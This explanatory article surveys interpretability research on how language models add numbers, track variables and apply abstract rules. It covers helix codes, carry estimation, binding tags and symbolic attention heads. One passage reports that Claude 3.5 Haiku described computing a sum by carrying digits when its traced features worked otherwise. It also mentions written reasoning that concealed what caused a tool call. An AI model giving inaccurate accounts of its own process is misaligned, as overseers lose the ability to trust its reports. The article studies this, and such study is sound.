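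The model splits the problem between two paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path determines the last digit. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5, much like an entry in a memorized addition table. Neither path determines the answer alone, since a sum near 92 could be 91 or 94, and a sum ending in 5 could be 15 or 85. Together they favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer, and the model does not have to carry a digit.

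The feature for 6 and 9 also works where there is no plus sign. It was active in an astronomical table, where the model had to predict that an observation starting at minute 6 ended at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959, which gives 1995 as the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature therefore behaves like a rule with two places that different numbers can fill, but it covers only one pair of last digits. A complete table needs 55 such entries, even if order doesn't matter.

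### How the model explained its answer

After the model answered 95, the researchers asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is a correct way to add, but the traced features had not produced the answer that way. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as for the sum alone.

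This is probably because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe adding, which usually mention carrying. Training also adjusted its weights to make correct sums more likely, but nothing in that process required its explanations to match the method it learned. A model's account of its own method can therefore be fluent and sensible but wrong about what the network does. In the "Baby Shark" experiment, for example, the written reasoning showed no sign of the vector that had caused the tool call.

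This example covers one question to one model, which answered in one word before explaining its answer. A model that writes out the ones, the carry and the tens in a chain of thought before answering may actually follow the schoolbook method.

### Numbers as angles

To find the last digit of a sum, a network needs activations that represent 6, 16 and 36 in the same way. It can get them by placing numbers around a circle. If each step of 1 turns a pointer by 36°, ten steps bring it back to the start. The number 36 then ends up at 216°, the same place as 6, and 59 ends up at 324°, the same place as 9. Adding the angles for 36 and 59 gives 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5.

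A circle with 100 steps can represent size. Each step is 3.6°, so 36 lies at 129.6° and 59 at 212.4°. Their total, 342°, is the position of 95. This circle is in principle enough for any sum below 100, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a slight error turns 95 into 94 or 96. On the ten-step circle, neighbours are 36° apart and harder to confuse, although numbers with the same last digit, such as 85 and 95, share a position. A network that uses both circles can take the rough size from the 100-step circle and the last digit from the ten-step circle, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with its two paths.

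Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles like these in three open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They described the activations for a number a with nine quantities. One is a itself, and the other eight are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

which give its position on circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. Because a circle combined with a straight line makes a spiral, they call this code a helix.

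The researchers tested the helix in GPT-J by replacing the model's activations for one number with the values the formula gives for another. For example, when the model received 20 + 59, they replaced the activations for 20 with the formula's values for 36 and measured how much the model's score for 95 rose. The average rise was 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations for the new number. A formula with nine powers of a in place of the circles produced an average rise of only 3.09. The helix did less well on multiplication and division, where a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size preserved more of the information the model used.

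Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the addition through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the codes for the two numbers to the last position in the text. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the activations at each position separately. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the code for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

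They call this the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on much smaller networks. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied one-layer transformers trained only on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and found that these networks added by rotation. The same year, Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on this task used a different method, which they named Pizza, so even a one-layer network's method can't be inferred from its task alone.

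One step of the Clock is still missing in GPT-J. Adding two angles by their sines and cosines requires multiplication, as in the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs do something equivalent, but could not isolate it. The code for the sum also explained less of Llama's behaviour than of GPT-J's or Pythia's. Llama got 98.0% of the sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

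### A bag of heuristics

An earlier study of some of the same models reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models have no general procedure for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics". They examined single neurons, the individual units of the MLPs, and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic.

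Each of these neurons tends to respond to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and it slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number has a particular last digit. No neuron contains the answer, but many of them raise the correct answer's score. For 36 + 59, suppose that one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 90 to 99, another those of odd numbers, and a third those of multiples of 5. The only number whose score is raised by all three is 95.

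Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to such patterns. The matching was loose, since a neuron's activity had to overlap with a pattern by only a little over 60%, and the researchers had chosen the patterns by eye. They got better evidence by switching off all the neurons for one pattern. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern then fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The model could still solve many problems because neurons for other patterns remained.

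They also looked at why the method fails. When the model got a problem wrong, the applicable neurons gave the correct answer less total support than when it got one right. They had expected too few heuristics to apply to the problems it got wrong, but slightly more neurons applied to those problems on average.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

A neuron that responds to odd sums implements a heuristic, but it also distinguishes the two positions on a two-step circle. Similarly, a neuron that responds to multiples of 5 picks out one position on a five-step circle. The same neurons can therefore fit both the heuristic and the circular accounts of addition. The accounts differ on whether these neurons form a loose collection or together carry out a single procedure.

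Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide the best evidence so far, from Llama 3.1 8B. They identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP, that perform most of that layer's addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the remaining neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%.

The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each circle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. Each neuron pushes the activations in a fixed direction on its group's circle, with a strength that depends on the two numbers being added. A group's pushes add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on the circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows on the ten-step and twenty-step circles both point to 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 10 or 20. The small circles make the answer more precise. When Feucht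 and colleagues switched off the two neurons for odd and even, the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the correct answer.

These results favour the circles, because neurons that look like isolated heuristics individually compute the sum systematically as a group. They also suggest how a network might do the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find, since each neuron in Llama multiplies two signals. In the questions about dates and times, many of the 28 neurons took one signal from each of the two numbers. In plain addition, however, both signals mixed the two numbers, so the details are still unclear.

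Llama uses the same neurons to answer questions about the calendar. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 as it does in ordinary addition, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could find the answer by rotating halfway around. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, if answers exactly 100 too high are also counted. The same procedure accepts numbers, months, weekdays and hours as values, so its input serves much of the purpose of a variable.

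Some of the disagreement remains. To steer the answer with the circles alone, Feucht and colleagues had to make the inserted signal ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the network contribute too. They studied only addition, whereas Nikankin and colleagues covered all four basic operations and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. The circles are the better description of how Llama 3.1 8B adds, but other models may add differently. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models trained on addition from scratch developed circular codes when each number took up several tokens. When each number was a single token, several strategies worked, and the choice of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, affected which representations appeared.

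### A carry between 0 and 1

The models in these studies store each number as one token, so they can add 36 and 59 without a separate carry. Other models split numbers into digits and write the leftmost digit first, before they have worked through the columns that determine whether to carry. *Close enough?* (2026), a paper on multiplication errors, reports evidence that models use separate circuits for ones, tens and hundreds even when a three-digit number is a single token, so carrying may be a problem for these models too.

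Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. Their finding is easier to follow with a shorter sum. The hundreds digit of 344 + 255 is 5, but the hundreds digit of 344 + 256 is 6, because the columns to the right now produce a carry. One way to find the carry is to calculate how close those columns come to filling another hundred:

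| Sum | Contribution of tens | Contribution of ones | Total | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 344 + 255 = 599 | 9/10 | 9/100 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 344 + 256 = 600 | 9/10 | 10/100 | 1.00 | 1 |

The carry is the whole-number part of the total. Wen and colleagues found that the model's activations change smoothly with this total, as if the model estimated it and then rounded down. A small error near a whole number would then produce the wrong carry and a digit one too high or too low. The model's mistakes clustered near whole numbers, and their frequency roughly matched what random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the estimate would produce. With that much noise, the model would wrongly carry about 42% of the time at a total of 0.99, about 2% at 0.9, and almost never at 0.5.

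The column sums were more reliable than the carries. Wen and colleagues trained probes to read the sum of each column and the carry from the model's activations. Combining the probe's column sums with the true carries gave the right digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% when they combined the true column sums with the probe's carries. The model's own output was right for 86.3% of digits, so the activations often held more accurate information than the model used.

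In an intervention that supports this account, pushing the activations towards a higher carry changed the digit, and cases near a threshold needed a smaller push. Most of the evidence comes from the last layer, however, so it shows the carry's final form but not how the model computes it. Qwen's carry has a definite role in the sum, but its value can drift, whereas a conventional program would store the carry as exactly 0, 1 or 2, and no small disturbance could turn one value into another.

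### Counters in small networks

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) looks for number variables in networks small enough to train many times. Each network receives between 1 and 20 item tokens, followed by a trigger token. It then has to output one response token per item and stop. No token stands for a number. The researchers left the counts 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to test whether the networks generalized.

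A simple program for this task needs one counter that adds 1 for each item, subtracts 1 for each response, and stops at 0. Grant and colleagues compared this program with the activations of recurrent networks, which carry a single vector from token to token and update it each time. They searched for a part of the vector that works as the counter, copied that part from one run into another, and checked how the second run continued. If the counter is 3 in the first run and 7 in the second, the second run should continue as if its counter were 3.

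In the version of the task with several kinds of item, the networks largely behaved this way. A program with a single counter matched their behaviour better than one that counts items and responses separately. The counter was spread over many units. In one network with 20 units, two units correlated closely with the count, but swapping only those two produced the expected behaviour in just 39.9% of trials, so relying on the correlation would have given the wrong location for the counter.

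The counter was also graded, in that swaps failed more often when the two counts were large or far apart, whereas a counter in a program works equally well for 2 and 17. People show similar effects when they compare numbers. The networks had more training on small numbers, since counting to 20 passes through 3, which may explain some of the difference.

When a small change to the task made the same token serve as both item and response, the original method found no good match to either program in one common type of recurrent network. A more flexible method matched the single-counter program in over 95% of trials, but it matched the two-counter program just as well, so it couldn't identify which one the network used.

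Small transformers solved the task without keeping a running count. At each step they recomputed the count from the earlier tokens, in effect adding 1 for every item and subtracting 1 for every response, and stopped when the total reached 0. They were as accurate as the recurrent networks, so only the interventions revealed the difference.

### Decoding the digits and returning the answer

If a model's activations contain the numbers in a readable form, a program can take them out and do the arithmetic exactly. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*, built such a system at the University of Waterloo around Llama 3.1 8B. Asked for 910 mod 213, the remainder when 910 is divided by 213, it works as follows:

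1. At layer 17, a trained encoder converts the activations at the last token into a vector of 2,048 numbers. This vector has a designed structure of roles and fillers, in which "hundreds" is bound to 9, "tens" to 1 and "ones" to 0, and the result is bound to "first number". An inverse operation recovers the filler of any role.
2. The system compares the problem type in this vector with the types it knows. If the best match scores 0.8 or less, the model continues undisturbed.
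3. Otherwise, a Python function for that type calculates the answer, here 58.
4. A trained decoder converts 58 back into activations. The system averages them with the original ones, and the remaining layers produce the output.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The unaided model had to answer immediately, and the fine-tuned model had extra weights trained on the same problems.

| Problem | Unaided | Chain of thought | Fine-tuned | With the Python rule |
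|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 53.5 | 69.7 | 51.5 | 98.7 |
| Multiplication (last three digits) | 1.1 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 95.6 |
| Greatest common divisor | 62.6 | 93.2 | 74.5 | 94.2 |
| Least common multiple (last three digits) | 2.5 | 10.8 | 2.0 | 87.3 |
| Remainder of a square | 7.0 | 32.7 | 5.5 | 58.9 |
| Bitwise AND | 2.7 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 91.2 |
| Bitwise XOR | 6.7 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 99.4 |
| Bitwise OR | 4.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 97.6 |
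| Addition (not in training) | 100.0 | 78.8 | 46.5 | 98.2 |
| Whole-number division (not in training) | 95.2 | 94.3 | 72.0 | 97.4 |

The gains are largest where Llama had almost no ability of its own, as in multiplication. Accuracy fell slightly on addition, where the system should not have intervened, perhaps because the 0.8 threshold sometimes let an unneeded rule run. The figures come from single runs on a fairly small 2024 model, and the study didn't compare the system with calling an ordinary calculator.

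Python makes no mistakes on these problems, so the remaining errors must arise when the system reads the problem or returns the result. The original encoder used only the last token and expected a fixed style of question. *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2026) replaced it with a small transformer that reads the activations at many tokens. On three-digit problems with varied wording and little training data, the new encoder averaged 93.1% and the old one 53.6%. Better reading probably accounts for much of the improvement. Dhanraj's thesis, *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models* (2025), reports that the old encoder misread about 0.5 of every 3 digits at its best layer, and the new one about 0.05.

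The system moves between internal and external symbols twice. The numbers start out as Llama's own activations. A simple encoder can separate the two operands and the operation, so the activations contain this information. However, the designers chose the roles for hundreds, tens and ones, and Llama may not use them when it calculates. The Python function is an external tool, even though it runs between two layers and the model never writes a request. The 0.8 threshold is external too. Like the router on the Raspberry Pi, it determines whether the tool is used, so the model doesn't make that decision. The decoder's output then goes back into Llama, where the later layers can still turn a correct result into a wrong answer.

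The Python function has no way to check whether its input is the right one, just as the calculator had none when it received 48 × 72. If the encoder reads 910 as 970, the function returns 118, the correct remainder for 970. This mistake is harder to spot than one in a written request, because someone would have to decode the vector at layer 17 to find it.

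## Keeping track of which value belongs to which variable

Adding 36 and 59 involves only the numbers themselves. A program gives its numbers names and then refers to them by name:

```
a = 5
b = a
c = 7
print(b)
```

This program prints 5. To predict that, a network has to find the line that sets b, go from there to the line that sets a, and return the 5. It also has to ignore the 7, which is closer to the question. A Python interpreter doesn't need to search because it keeps a table of names and values. It copies 5 into the entry for b at the second line and reads that entry at the fourth. A transformer starts without such a table, so it has to learn how to link b to 5 during training.

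### A small transformer learns to follow assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to give the value of a variable in programs like this one. Each program had 16 assignments and a last line that named the variable. An assignment set a single-letter variable either to a single digit or to another variable, and the named variable was one to four steps from its value. In the example above, b is two steps from its value.

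The other lines were distractors, and some branched off the chain that led to the answer, as "d = b" would in the example. The programs came from a random generator that favoured long chains, so the model couldn't succeed by picking the number at the end of the longest chain.

The model had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and its only training data were 450,000 of these programs. On 49,000 others, its accuracy rose in two sudden jumps:

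| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Answered with a digit, but chose it almost at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | up to 56% | Mostly gave the number on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | over 99.9% by the end | Followed the chain of assignments |

Five more training runs with different random starting points went through the same three phases.

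### A shortcut that survived training

In the middle phase, the model was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1, and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. It favored numbers near the top of the program and had not learned to follow a chain. The generator tended to put the starting number of a long chain near the top, so the model did better on these seemingly harder programs than on one-step programs, whose answer could be on any line. Someone who tested it only on long chains could easily have concluded that it was following them.

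The final accuracy of 99.9% suggests that the model had dropped the shortcut. Wu and colleagues checked this with interventions. For example, a program might contain b = 8, q = b and z = q, and require the model to give the value of z. They ran the model on the original program and then again with another digit, such as 3, in place of the 8. Then they copied the activations at one position and layer from the second run into the first. If the model now answered 3 in the first run, the copied activations carried the value.

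When the answer was not on the first two lines, attention heads copied the value along the chain. In layers 6 to 9, they copied it from the 8 to the b in "q = b", and from there to the q in "z = q". Heads in the last layers moved it to the end of the program, where the model gives its answer. One head took part in both the second and the third step, which suggests that the model reuses one procedure for different steps. In four-step programs the signal faded partway along the chain, so the evidence there is weaker.

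When the answer was on line 1, the first layer usually moved the value directly to the end of the program, bypassing the chain. Interventions on this direct route still worked more than 80% of the time at the end of training. The trained model kept this shortcut and also learned to follow the chain for cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Accuracy on ordinary test programs can't show this, because they are as long as the training programs and both methods answer them correctly. Wu and colleagues therefore tested the model on programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later. When it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, because the shortcut depended on the usual length. The four-line program above has its answer on line 1, so this model would probably get it wrong.

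Chain-following generalized much better. The training programs had at most four steps, but the model remained accurate on chains of up to 13 steps, as long as the answer was not on one of the first two lines. Another model was trained without 10% of the possible variable-number pairs and did about as well on those pairs as on the rest.

The activations also represent names and numbers separately. The answer changed as expected in 92% of cases when the researchers swapped only the 10 directions that best predicted the number, and in 87% when they swapped only the 26 that best predicted the variable's name. But they found no sign that the model keeps a table of every variable's current value, as an interpreter does. Linear probes at the end of each line recovered at most 31% of the values assigned so far, and the complete table in only 9% of cases. The model seems to move a value to where it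 is needed to answer the question, without recording all the others.

*Assign and Add* (2026) describes such a lookup in more detail, in a small transformer trained on assignments followed by an addition. The first layer tags each number with the name of the variable just before it. In the second layer, attention matches those names with the variables in the sum.

### Tags that link a name to its value

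Wu and colleagues designed their programs to require binding, but ordinary language models also learn to bind from text that wasn't written to teach it. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies Pythia and LLaMA models, mainly one with about 30 billion parameters. In a typical text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model must answer which city Bob lives in.

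They proposed that the model adds a tag to each word's vector:

- Alice: vector for "Alice" + name tag 1
- France: vector for "France" + country tag 1
- Bob: vector for "Bob" + name tag 2
- Thailand: vector for "Thailand" + country tag 2

To answer the question, the model looks for the country whose tag goes with Bob's. The tags, called binding ID vectors, only mark which items belong together and contain nothing about Bob or Thailand.

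The researchers estimated the difference between tag 1 and tag 2 by averaging over many texts, and used it to swap the tags on the two countries. The model then placed Bob in Paris, and its accuracy on the original question fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. When they swapped both, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

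Tags taken from one kind of text can also work in another. On questions about capitals with three pairs to track, the model answered 80% correctly with tags from a task about fruit and 88% with tags from the capitals task itself. Guessing would give 33%. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model bound items by another method.

Unlike memory addresses, the tags work only if they are different enough from each other. A computer never confuses adjacent addresses such as 1,000 and 1,001, but when Feng and Steinhardt made two tags too similar, the model could no longer tell the pairs apart, and its accuracy fell towards chance.

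### When position isn't enough

These experiments mostly used two or three pairs. Later studies found that the tags largely record order, so that one marks the first pair, another the second, and so on. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, asked whether order is enough when a list grows to 20 groups. They found that it becomes unreliable in the middle of the list, where two other mechanisms supplement it. Take the text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie":

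- The positional mechanism uses the order of the clauses. Asked what Ann loves, the model finds that Ann is in the second clause and retrieves the food from the second clause.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word itself. When the model reaches "pie", it can copy the name Ann to that position. Asked what Ann loves, it looks for the food that carries the name Ann.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer. Asked who loves pie, the model can't look for a name that carries the word "pie", because "Ann" comes first and attention only looks back. Instead, the position of "pie" stores a pointer that came from "Ann" and leads back to it.

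All three normally give the same answer, so the researchers constructed pairs of texts that pull them apart. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. Just before the model retrieved its answer to the first question, they replaced the activations at the last token with those from the second text. The new answer depends on what these activations contain:

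| Content of the copied activations | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| "Second clause" (positional) | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | tea |

"Pie" is also the correct answer to the second question, so the activations might have contained the finished answer rather than a pointer. To rule this out, the researchers changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first text. The model did not answer "cod", which fits the pointer explanation because the first text had no "cod" to retrieve. When they copied the activations one layer later, the model did answer "cod", because by then it had retrieved the word.

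In lists of 20 groups, the positional answer dominated at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many other answers came from clauses close to the right position, as if the tag gave only an approximate position. In the middle of the list, the model relied more on the lexical mechanism when the answer was the last item in its group, and more on the reflexive mechanism when it was the first. This pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the tasks, and two did all ten.

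Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a formula that scores every clause i in the list:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

p, l and r are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on p, and it is wider when p is near the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each add a spike at one clause. The researchers fitted the weights to part of their intervention data and tested the formula on the rest.

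For the smallest Gemma model on one task, the formula's predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all clauses as equally likely, because it assigned all the probability to one clause that was often wrong. These scores compare probabilities averaged over many interventions, so 0.95 does not mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The test is still demanding, because the interventions made the mechanisms point to different answers. When the mechanisms pointed to the same answer, as they do in normal text, the model consistently answered correctly.

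The balance changed when the researchers put filler sentences between the clauses. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except in the first group, and the lexical mechanism weakened too. This may help explain why language models often overlook facts in the middle of long texts. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) supports the distinction between position and word. It used a different method and found separate directions for each in the signals that attention heads compare.

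### How close this comes to a programmer's variable

A variable in a computer program can hold any value, and the networks come close to this flexibility. Wu and colleagues' model handled name-number pairs it had never seen, and Feng and Steinhardt could replace France with another country without changing the value linked to Bob.

A program can also have as many variables as fit in memory, and it retrieves each one equally reliably. Language models vary widely in how many pairs of variables and values they can hold. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) tested 30 open models on lists of pairs followed by distracting text. Pythia-70M, the weakest, couldn't hold even one pair, with 7% accuracy where chance was 4%. Three models could hold 24, the most the test allowed, so their real limits are unknown. The results from *Mixing Mechanisms* suggest that pairs start to interfere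 with their neighbours well before a model loses them altogether.

The greatest difference is in reassignment. If a program later sets a to 9, the interpreter overwrites the 5. In a transformer, the activations for the earlier line stay unchanged, so the model has to determine which value is current.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies a simple case in which box R contains a rabbit, box S contains a sock, and someone then swaps their contents. A program would exchange the two stored values, but the four models tested kept the original bindings and applied the swap only when asked a question. Asked about box R, they looked up the original contents of box S. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of these questions correctly, compared with 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

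In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for longer series of changes, mainly in CodeLlama-13B. At the end of a text about seven boxes, probes could predict with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box that the question was about. Accuracy was below 30% for the location of objects across all the boxes. The model apparently gathers the information it needs to answer the question without updating a complete record as it reads.

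Their most revealing result concerns removal. After an instruction to remove the hat from box 0, the model tags the hat as removed, but the tag that affects its answer doesn't specify the box. This works in the standard test, where each object is in only one place. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail on texts that the test left out, and it did:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
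|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from box 0, but the hat is in box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The figures show how often the model wrongly treated the object as gone. Erasing the tag at the best layer restored the missing hat in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's. As with the line-1 shortcut, the model had scored well on a standard test with a method that worked only because of how the test was built. The larger model's 1% in the last row shows that such faults can become rarer with scale, though it still often made the other two mistakes.

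### Old values that stay in the text

When a text changes one variable many times, the old values interfere with recall of the current one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, call an answer a "stale binding" if it gives an old value of the right variable. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, 331 of 333 errors were stale bindings. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be values from just before the current one when there are few updates, and from much further back when there are more.

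Guo and colleagues use a one-layer transformer to explain the competition. An attention head divides its attention among earlier positions. Suppose the current value always gets three times as much attention as each old value. It then gets 3/4 of their combined attention when there is one old value, but only 3/12, or 1/4, when there are nine.

The current value is often still in the activations when the model gets the answer wrong. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, a probe gave the correct value an average probability of 85%, compared with 3% to 6% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Shifting attention from the old values to the current one raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 42% to 89% without making any correct answers wrong. This is good evidence that the model fails at selecting the value, but the intervention isn't a practical repair for open-ended text, because a separate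 program first had to identify the current value.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models lists that assigned values to 46 categories, up to 300 times each. As the lists grew, average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% to 3%, while accuracy on the first value fell to 25%. People usually show the opposite pattern, with new information disrupting old information more than old disrupts new. OpenAI's o1 recalled the first values perfectly even in the longest lists but ranked 35th on the latest ones, so reasoning models were not always better at recalling the latest values. Claude 4.5 Opus was almost equally good at both.

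Guo and colleagues got much better results from some newer models. After 256 changes to one variable, GPT-4o gave the current value in 4 of 36 cases, even when it could reason briefly, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in all 36. The conversations in Guo and colleagues' tests had 384 exchanges, whereas Chattaraj and Raj's longest lists had 13,800 entries, which may explain some of the difference.

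### Writing the current values down

A reasoning model can write out the current values before it answers, so that it doesn't have to recover them all from its activations at once. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested this with an agent that had to move files without touching any that were locked. From time to time, a message announced that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work out the current state from the starting state and all the changes since.

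Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. When it reasoned before each command, about 2% did. The written reasoning influenced the command. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the model followed that reasoning, even when it contradicted the actual history. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, gave its account of carrying the 1 after it had given its answer.

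A model's notes can become outdated, just as values can. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then received a message about a change that locked it. Without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases if the note was still in its input, but in only 10 if Mouseli and Moayedi had removed the notes. Even with new reasoning, it made the mistake in 21 cases.

The content of a model's written reasoning matters more than its length. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) trained models on stories in which characters form beliefs about where an object is. Models that wrote out the full state after each step reached 87% accuracy, while those that described only the changes reached 44%, despite writing nearly as much. In counting tasks, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found that reasoning models retrieve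 the items one by one and keep a clearer internal record of their progress.

Even so, strong reasoning models can lose track when each change depends on the one before. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or files among 16 slots, and asked what was in one slot at the end. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and ran out of space before reaching an answer on 9 others. When the prompt listed the final contents of the slots, both models answered all 40 correctly. Newer models have since replaced both.

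In one failure, Claude Opus 4.8 traced a slot's contents backwards through 210 correct steps and then picked the wrong slot in one operation. A complete trace of that log would take about 280 steps. As in the Tower of Hanoi, even a small, independent chance of error at each step would add up. At 99.8% accuracy per step, a model would complete about 57% of such traces without an error, which is close to Opus's 18 correct answers out of the 31 it finished (58%).

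## Attention heads that carry out an abstract rule

The variables in a program have names that a model can look up. A rule can also have variables that nobody has named, in which case the model has to work out from examples which items play the same part. Consider these three lines:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The first two lines follow the pattern A-B-A, so the next word should be "ks". If they had followed A-B-B, as in "iac ^ ilege ^ ilege", the next word would be "ixe".

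The words in these lines are tokens picked at random, so a model is unlikely to have learned in training what follows "ks" and "ixe", and neither word appears earlier in the text. The third line alone doesn't determine the answer, because the same two words need a different ending under each rule. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns like these to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants.

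In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave the task to Llama-3.1 70B. After two examples, the model was right 95% of the time. A model that just copied one of the two words in the last line would be right about half the time.

### From words to stand-ins and back

Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head solve the task in turn:

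1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the third word of each complete line. At the second "iac", such a head finds the matching word, which is first in the line. It copies the position, "first", and leaves the word behind. The same happens at the second "ptest", so both places now hold the same stand-in, A.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, act at the end of the text. They attend to the third place in each complete line, where they find A both times, and predict that A comes next.
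3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, turn A back into a word. They attend to the first word of the unfinished line and copy "ks".

Under the A-B-B rule, the first stage would match the third word with the second, and the stand-in would be B. The last stage requires a link between A and "ks". Yang and colleagues assume that the model makes this link with tags like those Feng and Steinhardt found.

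Researchers already knew of ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Symbolic induction heads do the same with variables that stand in for tokens. In Llama, the two kinds are mostly different heads. Scores on the tests for the two kinds barely correlate across heads (0.11, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

### Swapping the rule while keeping the answer

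To test the first two stages, Yang and colleagues wrote a second text that follows A-B-B but has the same answer:

```
ilege ^ iac ^ iac
yi ^ ptest ^ ptest
ixe ^ ks ^
```

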